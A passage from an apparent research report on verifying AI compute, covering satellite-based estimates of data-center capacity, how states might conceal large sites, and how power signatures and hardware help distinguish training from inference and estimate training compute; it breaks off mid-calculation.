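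The Ulanqab site shows how such a mistake could happen. VNET owns the campus. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both entries as speculative. If the site's 221 MW powered GB200-class chips, it would have about 267,000 H100e rather than 123,000. US export controls make those chips unlikely in China. In a country where both Huawei and Nvidia can sell their best chips, export controls would not help an analyst choose between the two estimates.

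### How accurate the estimates are

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications imply that a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it. The model's actual errors have been much smaller. It was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, they compared its results with a different reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

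These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference values, so the range partly reflects how well the model fits the cases used to adjust it. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

Epoch AI claims more generally that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If an estimate is 100 MW, the true value would then have an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. That range corresponds to between 34,000 and 67,000 GB200-class chips.

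Several independent sources can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from published power figures and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. At Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, that is 105 MW of IT power, enough for about 50,000 GB200-class chips.

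At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range. A guide from the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW and considers them consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would fit many other figures too. The guide's author also worked on Epoch AI's satellite pictures, so this isn't an outside review. The substations were more informative. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 MW, and a third, still unexplained substation was about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later announced that xAI had requested that amount.

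Permits and company statements can mislead an analyst who doesn't check them against images. In April 2025, Colossus had 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The same month, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, was also unrealistic.

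As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of global capacity. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the missing capacity is probably small, old or not yet catalogued rather than hidden.

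### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Horinger is a harder case than Omaha because Epoch AI doesn't list regulatory filings among its evidence. It used satellite pictures, announcements by Huawei and local officials, and its own estimates of Huawei's chip supply.

Builders began clearing three zones in October 2023. The West and South zones later received enough cooling for AI chips, but the North Zone did not. Epoch AI relied on small details in satellite images to judge when each building started operating. One detail is a coloured fringe around cooling fans that are turning. A satellite camera typically records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI saw these fringes on Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 it also saw condensed water vapour above some of the building's cooling towers, which suggested that they were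 still running.

Building 4 also had its cooling towers by March 2026, but Epoch AI did not count the building because there was no vapour above the towers and a crane still stood over the site. By May, the fans had coloured fringes and cars were parked in front of the building.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 1, 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
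| August 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Spinning fans are good evidence that the cooling is on, but they don't show how many racks contain chips. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That district has many other data centers, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the average. Epoch AI's estimate for the three operating buildings is 81,000 H100e, but they would have about 107,000 if they were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

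The site's power supply provides a check on the 76% occupancy estimate. Xataka gives the capacity of four buildings as 286 MW. 76% of that is 217 MW, almost exactly the forecast for December 2026, so 286 MW is presumably the IT power the buildings could support when full. Epoch AI compared the 286 MW with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, but the substation also has to power the cooling. At a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, four full buildings would need 343 to 400 MW, more than the substation can supply, while at 76% occupancy they would need about 260 to 300 MW. If 286 MW is the IT power at full occupancy, the substation's capacity supports the occupancy adjustment, and Huawei would need another power supply for Building 6. That new supply should be visible from above.

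An official total for the district is less helpful because the article that reports it doesn't give the arithmetic precision. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that local authorities count 62 data-center projects at various stages and about 146,000 petaflops of installed AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits. If the official figure is also for 8-bit arithmetic and is up to date, Epoch AI's estimate is too high, since it exceeds the district's total. If the official figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's campus would have about 80,000 petaflops at that precision, or 55% of the total, which is believable for the largest owner.

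Building 6 is forecast to provide less computing power per megawatt than the existing buildings, although newer chips are usually expected to do more with each watt. Huawei reportedly plans to put 100,000 of its coming Ascend 950 accelerators there, and Epoch AI assumes 76% of that number. Those chips would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 in the existing buildings. An analyst who extrapolated from Google's chips would expect an increase. Part of the reason for the drop may be that H100e measures only arithmetic performance and ignores any improvement in memory or links.

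Horinger is clearly much smaller than the largest American sites. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and none of the corrections above is nearly large enough to close that 14-fold gap.

### Misread, invisible and idle cooling

Epoch AI's largest published error was in its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. A cooling tower evaporates water, so each of its fans can remove much more heat than a fan that only blows air over dry coils. The model therefore returned a figure that was too high, 1.5 GW. At that IT power, the chip formula would have given more than 700,000 GB200-class chips for the building.

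The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. If it had only doubled the result, they might have accepted it. Comparing power with floor area is useful, but it catches only large errors.

Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI can recognise the buildings but can't apply its cooling model to them. An analyst has to rely on generators, substations and permits instead. Such a building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators, so for now a lack of visible cooling doesn't rule out a large AI site. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack uses more power.

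Cooling equipment can also be in place long before any chips are running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at Vineland that was due to start operating in October 2025. A drone's ordinary photos showed cooling units all over the roof, but its thermal images showed that they were all cold. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in showing its value, but the cold units would be hard to explain if 50 MW of chips were running in the building.

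If nobody has checked a site for heat or moving fans, the date its buildings started work has to be assumed. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI assumed that each building started work three months after its construction was complete. A shortage of chips or electricity could easily make that date wrong by months. Better thermal satellites may help. SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres, which should be enough to see whether a large data hall is warm.

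### How easily a state could hide a site

Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders could find most sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if the owner makes no effort to hide them.

| Size | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
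| 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e, 0.1 MW | Small air conditioners on a 12-metre container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mostly from a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit is also based on power rather than computing capacity, so a site just below it can have more computing capacity as chips improve. With GB200-class chips, 10 MW already supports about 12,000 H100e, and with the mix of chips that Epoch AI expects at Omaha in 2028, it would support about 23,000.

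Even so, 10 MW is very little for frontier training. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Supplying that much compute with GB200-class chips would take about 2 GW, or some 200 sites of 10 MW each, and the developer would have to train one model across all of them.

A state would therefore have to hide something larger. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they don't rule it out. The difficulty depends partly on which chips the state can get. A site with that much computing capacity needs about 83 MW of IT power if it uses GB200-class chips. Huawei chips, at the Horinger ratio, would raise that to about 210 MW and produce two and a half times as much heat.

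Building underground hides the halls but not the heat. A river could carry the heat away without any fans. If a site released 100 MW into a river that carries 100 cubic metres of water per second, the water would warm by only

100 MW ÷ (100 m³/s × 4.19 MJ per m³ per °C) ≈ 0.24 °C

which would be hard to notice from orbit. The excavation is a greater risk. It takes months or years and produces a lot of rock, although the builders could pretend to be digging a mine. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction.

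The sea would absorb the heat even better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site of 100,000 H100e is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Thermal sensors would probably fail to find it except in very shallow or calm water. It would be easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Maintenance ships might also reveal the site later. An underground site is much easier to maintain than an underwater one and easier to build in secret, but it may be easier to find once it is running.

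Chip sales put only a loose limit on how many AI chips a state can hide. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could also trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips.

All these plans try to hide the building, but a state may only need to hide its purpose. Scher and Thiergart think satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from others, and there are many others to hide among. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some far larger than 10 MW. Unusually dense cooling might arouse suspicion, and it helped Epoch AI separate the zones at Horinger,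 but cryptocurrency mines also produce a lot of heat in a small space. Electricity records would show a steady load day and night, but so would those of many factories, and outsiders can't see the records without the utility's cooperation. Second-to-second fluctuations in power could reveal more about what the chips are doing, but satellites can't measure them.

China Mobile and two of China's largest banks have data centers near Huawei's in Horinger. A state that wanted to hide 100 MW of AI training would probably find it easier to build a data center openly in a district like this, under a bank's name, than to put one in a cavern or in pressure vessels under the sea.

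## Telling training from inference and from other computing

An inspector who listed every chip, cable and disk in a data center could quickly rule out some uses, but might still not know whether its owner trains AI models there or only runs them. The table compares the typical equipment of four kinds of computing site that use a lot of electricity.

| | Training cluster | Inference site | Scientific supercomputer | Bitcoin mine |
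|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI accelerators | AI accelerators, sometimes designed for inference | CPUs, often with accelerators | Chips that do only one calculation |
| Fast network | Joins all the chips | Joins groups of chips, sometimes all of them | Joins all the nodes | None |
| Memory | High-bandwidth | High-bandwidth, or cheaper kinds | High-bandwidth or ordinary | Very little |
| Storage | Large and fast, for data and saved copies of the model | Enough for finished models and users' data | Large and fast, for results | Very little |

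Bitcoin mines are the easiest to exclude. Their chips can compute only one mathematical function, so they can't run a neural network. Each machine works alone, so the owner needs only an ordinary internet connection. Some miners of other cryptocurrencies used GPUs, mainly for Ethereum until it ended mining in 2022, but they didn't need fast links between the cards.

Scientific supercomputers and training clusters have similar networks, so the chips are a better way to tell them apart. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't, and Nvidia has removed most of the capability for it from some recent accelerators. Blackwell Ultra performs about a fiftieth as many 64-bit operations per second as the H100. A hall full of Blackwell Ultras is therefore unlikely to be for traditional simulation, but H100s could be used for simulation or AI.

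Storage is weaker evidence. A training cluster has to save its progress regularly in case a machine fails. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full training state of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is about 6.5 TB. A site that only runs the model needs about 0.8 TB for the 16-bit parameters and rarely has to write them again. But simulations also save their progress, and an inference site may store large amounts of users' documents and partly processed conversations.

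### Fast networks at inference sites

Inference was easier to recognise when a model fitted into one server. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. Operators also spread models over more chips than they need, because this lets them serve many users faster. Huawei's paper on serving models with the CloudMatrix 384 describes placing a model's experts on 320 processor dies, two to a chip, so that tokens constantly cross the fast links. An inspector could easily mistake such a system for a training machine.

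Training and inference still differ in how many chips the fast network has to connect. In inference, the chips that run one copy of a model exchange a lot of data with one another but little more than text with everything else. RAND's proposal for closed pods relies on this difference, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a similar limit for groups of 128 chips.

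An owner who only wants to serve users can save money by leaving groups of chips unconnected to each other, so a full-speed network across tens of thousands of chips is some evidence of training. It isn't strong evidence, because an owner who might later switch the site to training has good reason to pay for the whole network at the start.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

The type of chip in a cluster is weak evidence of whether the cluster is for training or inference, as a reported plan by DeepSeek shows. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT accelerators at a data center in Inner Mongolia for inference, and that it currently has no plans to train on them. According to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan.

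Huawei describes the 950DT as its chip for "decode and training" and a sister chip, the 950PR, as its chip for prefill and recommendation systems. Prefill and decode are the two stages of inference. During prefill, the model processes a user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory speed mostly determines how fast it can do so.

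Epoch AI reports that the 950PR and 950DT share the same compute die but differ in their memory. The 950PR has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. With the 28 GB model from the earlier comparisons, a 950PR could generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user, and a 950DT 143. Because fast memory is useful for decode as well as for training, the order for 950DTs gives little reason to favour training or inference as the explanation. An order for 950PRs would have been better evidence of inference.

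The links between the chips don't reveal whether they are for training or inference either. Huawei gives both versions 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth, 2.5 times that of the Ascend 910C. It has also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that joins 8,192 of the 950DTs. If DeepSeek bought the chips in that form, it would get groups of thousands of tightly linked accelerators even if it only wanted to serve users.

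The delivery schedule fits inference somewhat better than training. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* relays that shortages of memory and other parts could limit Huawei's output of the chip to the low hundreds of thousands this year, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. A company can use each delivery to serve users straight away, whereas a single large training run would have to wait for more chips or start small.

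DeepSeek could still decide to train models at the site. At the 8-bit speed that Huawei advertises, 160,000 chips equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger in August 2026. Chinese chips can evidently train models, since Outlook Business also reports that the delivery company Meituan said it had trained one on 50,000 of them. The 160,000 chips would use only part of the site, which DeepSeek plans to expand to about a gigawatt, so the rest could hold other chips for training. If DeepSeek began to train on the 950DTs, the building would not have to change, so an outsider would need to measure what the chips were doing to notice.

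### The power rhythm of training

In synchronous training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and waiting in unison. At every step, they draw a lot of power during the forward and backward passes, then much less while they wait for the all-reduce. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate.

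These drops add up across a cluster. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) takes an H100 that draws 700 W at full load and 100 W when idle, with power supplies that are 90% efficient. The swing for each GPU, measured at the grid, is

(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 W

or about 67 MW for 100,000 GPUs that all go idle together.

Inference normally has no such shared rhythm. Users' requests arrive at different times, the software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones, and separate copies of the model don't wait for one another.

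The swing from a real training cluster may be much smaller than 67 MW, because chips go idle only during communication that doesn't overlap with computation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) attributes the swings to this exposed communication. A fast network and well-written software reduce it, so an efficient cluster's power should swing less than a badly designed one's. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training with a power drop of about 30% during each exchange, compared with 80% for a single H100.

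### Measuring a single GPU

In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that classifying chips' workloads by power consumption would probably be difficult if a government was determined to cheat. Several researchers have since tried it, starting with individual GPUs.

The cheapest method uses sensors already in the GPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. It covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The non-AI runs included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier fitted to labelled examples separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

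The detection method caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. If a forecaster initially put the probability of training at 20%, a flag would raise it to 89%. But about 62% of the runs in the experiment were training, and a regulator might monitor far more chips doing other work. If only 1% of the monitored runs were training, about three out of four flags would be false.

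The classifier also worked less well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data-center GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, but a classifier trained on a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-center chips. A more basic weakness is that software under the owner's control reads the counters, so an inspector has to trust the values.

An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring the current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even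 for models that weren't in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, followed the same design with 300 new recordings and scored 0.933, compared with 0.955 for the original, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three classes equal weight.

A single GPU doesn't have to wait for others, so this classifier couldn't rely on the pause for the all-reduce. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out most during the optimizer's update, when the GPU mainly moves data in and out of memory and its power briefly dips. They made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large run with longer steps, some five-second recordings would not contain a complete update.

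Kimpson's main experiment tested a method that needs no examples of training. The owner of a GPU declares what it will do, the inspector records the current during that work, and a statistical model then flags any current that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a very small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and idling.

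The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 training episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a simulation or a new kind of inference.

An honest mistake in the recordings can make this monitor useless. When Kimpson fitted it only to token generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle, which was an obvious failure. Kimpson then kept the same incomplete model but also used idle time to set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms that would have revealed the problem to the inspector. The inspector can expose the fault by running some known training and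 checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

Deliberate disguise can lower the detection rates in studies like these.

### Measuring a whole site

Putting a probe on every GPU in a 100,000-GPU cluster would be a huge undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on a building's power supply could detect training instead. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model of training power. The simulated site ran several small training jobs alongside a large one that accounted for 90% of the peak computing power. For comparison, they replaced the large training job with inference.

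The step time of a real run drifts as machines slow down, overheat or wait for a congested link, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. Measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame.
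3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping too far between them.
4. Report training if the average strength along that path exceeds a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings would trigger a false alarm. The tracker then detected at least 96% of the training recordings, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simple fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% with moderate drift.

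A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because the average of a cycle that repeats every second is nearly constant.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything large. The researchers therefore also combined the results over time. The combined test raised only three false alarms across 2,000 simulated days of inference.

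These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements but couldn't check it against data from a whole site, because companies keep that data secret. Kimpson and colleagues had to write the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings.

### How long a step really takes

The simulation assumed that training repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, or at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz). That corresponds to steps of 0.7 to 2 seconds. Llama 3 405B offers a check on this assumption. Meta trained it on about 16,000 H100s with batches of up to 16 million tokens, at a utilisation of about 40%. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, one step required

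6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 operations

and the cluster performed

16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second

Dividing the two gives about 6 seconds per step, or 0.17 Hz. That is a third of the lowest frequency in the simulation.

DeepSeek's V3 was slower still, at about 20 seconds per training step. The company reported that training on a trillion tokens took 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s. At V3's largest batch size, about 63 million tokens, that is about 15,900 steps.

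| Run | Time per step | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated training | 0.7 to 2 s | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz |
| Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run | 4.8 s | 0.21 Hz |
| Llama 3 405B | 6 s | 0.17 Hz |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 s | 0.05 Hz |

The assumption does fit some training. With the same batch, chips and utilisation as Llama 3 405B, a model of 70 billion parameters would need about one second per step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The simulated rhythm is at the fast end of that range, so the largest runs may well be slower.

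The tracker might find some of these slower runs anyway. It searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, and a load that switches abruptly between high and low also varies at multiples of its basic frequency, much as a musical note has overtones. For a swing of 667 W per GPU and chips that compute 80% of the time, the strength of the variation at *n* times the basic frequency is

2 × 667 ÷ (π*n*) × |sin(0.8π*n*)|

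This gives about 250 W at the basic frequency, 200 W at twice that frequency and 135 W at three times. For Llama 3, the two higher frequencies are 0.33 and 0.5 Hz, within the search range. For V3, the overtones in that range are much weaker and only 0.05 Hz apart, too close for the tracker to separate. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test either case.

They point out that an inspector could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. To cover as many steps of Llama 3 as the original frames cover of a run at one step per second, each frame would have to last 96 seconds and the whole recording 30 minutes. An inspector who can watch a run for weeks could easily record for that long. But the published detection rate of 96% might not hold at low frequencies, where slow changes in cooling or in users' demand could interfere more.

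#### Faster cycles within a step

Power also varies within each step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz while the chips are computing, on top of the slower cycle that repeats with each step. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the grid, attributes fast oscillations to slow machines, idle gaps in pipeline parallelism and waits for communication.

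Some of these cycles could fall between the two ranges. Meta's cluster held 128 copies of Llama 3, so each copy processed about 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens in every step. If each copy had processed its sequences one at a time, in sync with the others, the cluster's power draw would have risen and fallen about every 0.4 seconds. But pipeline parallelism staggers the work across chips, so the total power probably varied much less at that rate than this suggests.

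An inspector who relied on fast cycles would need a faster meter, because measuring a frequency takes more than two readings per cycle. A fluctuation at 30 Hz, for example, requires more than 60 readings a second. The inspector also couldn't assume that a 1 Hz cycle was a full training step. If it were a cycle within a step, any estimate of the batch size or model based on it would be badly wrong.

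### Smoothing and look-alikes

Companies have a strong reason to remove the rhythm even if nobody inspects them, because large power swings can damage electrical equipment and destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack with batteries and filters that spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. That is longer than a training step of either Llama 3 or V3, so a meter on the grid side would record little of the rhythm. An inspector could instead put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

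Software can smooth the load too. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a program that keeps GPUs busy during the gaps in training and draws nearly 800 W per GPU in GB200 racks. If these GPUs draw about 1,200 W the rest of the time, power falls by only about a third during communication. The operators used the program on a real training cluster, so an inspector can't treat smoothing as a sign that the owner is hiding something, or conclude from a flat load that a site isn't training.

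Ordinary inference can also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention groups of servers that do only prefill, and large batch jobs that no user is waiting for, such as evaluations of a new model. Both repeat similar calculations and data transfers, possibly at regular intervals. A program that sends requests at fixed intervals would also produce a regular pattern.

The hardware itself can also cause false alarms. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the card's power control, which appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less for a large cluster because the cards' control systems don't act in unison. Independent fluctuations from *N* cards grow roughly with the square root of *N*, while a synchronous training signal grows with *N*. Going from one card to 10,000 would multiply the control signal by about 100 and the training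 signal by 10,000.

Scientific simulation is probably the workload most easily mistaken for training. A climate model advances in time steps, and after each one the processors must exchange results with their neighbours before continuing. The facility study compared training only with inference, so its false-alarm rate doesn't cover supercomputers. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific computing, but these were mostly short tests on single GPUs, so they can't show what an outside meter would record for a whole supercomputer.

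Reinforcement learning could cause the opposite error, in which a detector misses training that nobody tried to hide. The developer uses much of the computing power to generate attempts, which is physically the same as inference, and updates the model only occasionally. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings included no reinforcement learning.

### Total load and waveform

A site's total load is the easiest power figure to obtain but the least useful for identifying AI. Satellite pictures of cooling equipment give an estimate of capacity, and a utility's records give consumption, but 100 MW could power a training cluster, an inference site or a cryptocurrency mine. A typical utility meter records average power over about 15 minutes. Llama 3 would complete about 150 training steps in that time, so the average would hide the rise and fall in power with each step.

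Even sudden changes in a site's electrical load don't prove that it runs AI. *From Barrier to Bridge* quotes an official at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, comparing AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". Analysts who know the area could easily rule out a steel mill, but they might not be able to rule out another kind of data center.

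The waveform, or how power changes from moment to moment, is much more informative, but for most sites an inspector can record it only with a meter on the site's own supply. Very large sites may be an exception. Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, so a grid operator with fast sensors could notice a large training run from some distance. But those sensors record the combined effect of everything connected nearby. In a district like Horinger, where Huawei's buildings stand among those of banks and telephone companies, the operator would still need a meter on each building's supply to tell which one was training.

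## From a chip count to an estimate of training compute

A chip count shows what a site can do, but forecasters and regulators usually want to know how much computation a developer put into one model. Legal thresholds such as 10^26 operations refer to that total, the model's training compute. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

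The peak rate comes from the manufacturer's specifications, and utilisation is the share of that rate the training run achieves. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The analyst also has to guess the precision, because it can't be determined by looking at the building. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories reach up to 35% utilisation at 8 bits and 40% at 16. At those rates, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits or 3.4 × 10^26 at 16.

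### Llama 3 405B

Meta published nearly everything an outsider needs to test the formula. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company reports that it trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s at 16 bits, with a utilisation of 38% to 43% depending on the stage, and that the run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs

16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second

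and needs about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to reach the reported total.

The standard rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the total by another route, without any information about the hardware. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

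6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This agreement is a weak check on the formula because both figures depend on a count of useful operations. Meta may well have used the same rule to calculate its total, and utilisation is itself that count divided by the peak. Training time is a better test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of this model at 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, ten days longer than the formula predicts.

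Interruptions explain most of the difference. In one 54-day period, the training job stopped 466 times, and Meta had planned only 47 of those stops. Meta says the cluster did useful training for more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 90%, 68 days of training would take 75 calendar days.

Averaged over all 30.84 million GPU-hours, utilisation was therefore about 35% instead of 40%. An analyst who knows only the start and end dates of a run should use the lower figure, because the higher one would make the estimate about 15% too high.

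The number of chips would cause a bigger error. The cluster had 24,576 GPUs, which an outsider could have worked out by counting its switches correctly. If she had assumed that all of them worked on this model for 68 days at 40% utilization, she would have estimated 5.7 × 10^25 operations, 50% more than the true figure.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the 50,000 chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million GPU-hours. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had access to far more chips, about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures.

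The two numbers are compatible, because SemiAnalysis estimated how many chips DeepSeek had, and DeepSeek reported how long it used some of them to train one model. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and training V3 would use 0.6% of that.

DeepSeek also says that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. If the share was a fifth for V3, the whole programme took about 14 million GPU-hours, which 50,000 chips could supply in 12 days.

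It is still worth asking whether 2.788 million GPU-hours is enough to train such a model. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million of them on pretraining, with 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the rule of six to such models by counting only these active parameters, which gives

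6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Dividing by the pretraining time in GPU-seconds gives the speed of each chip:

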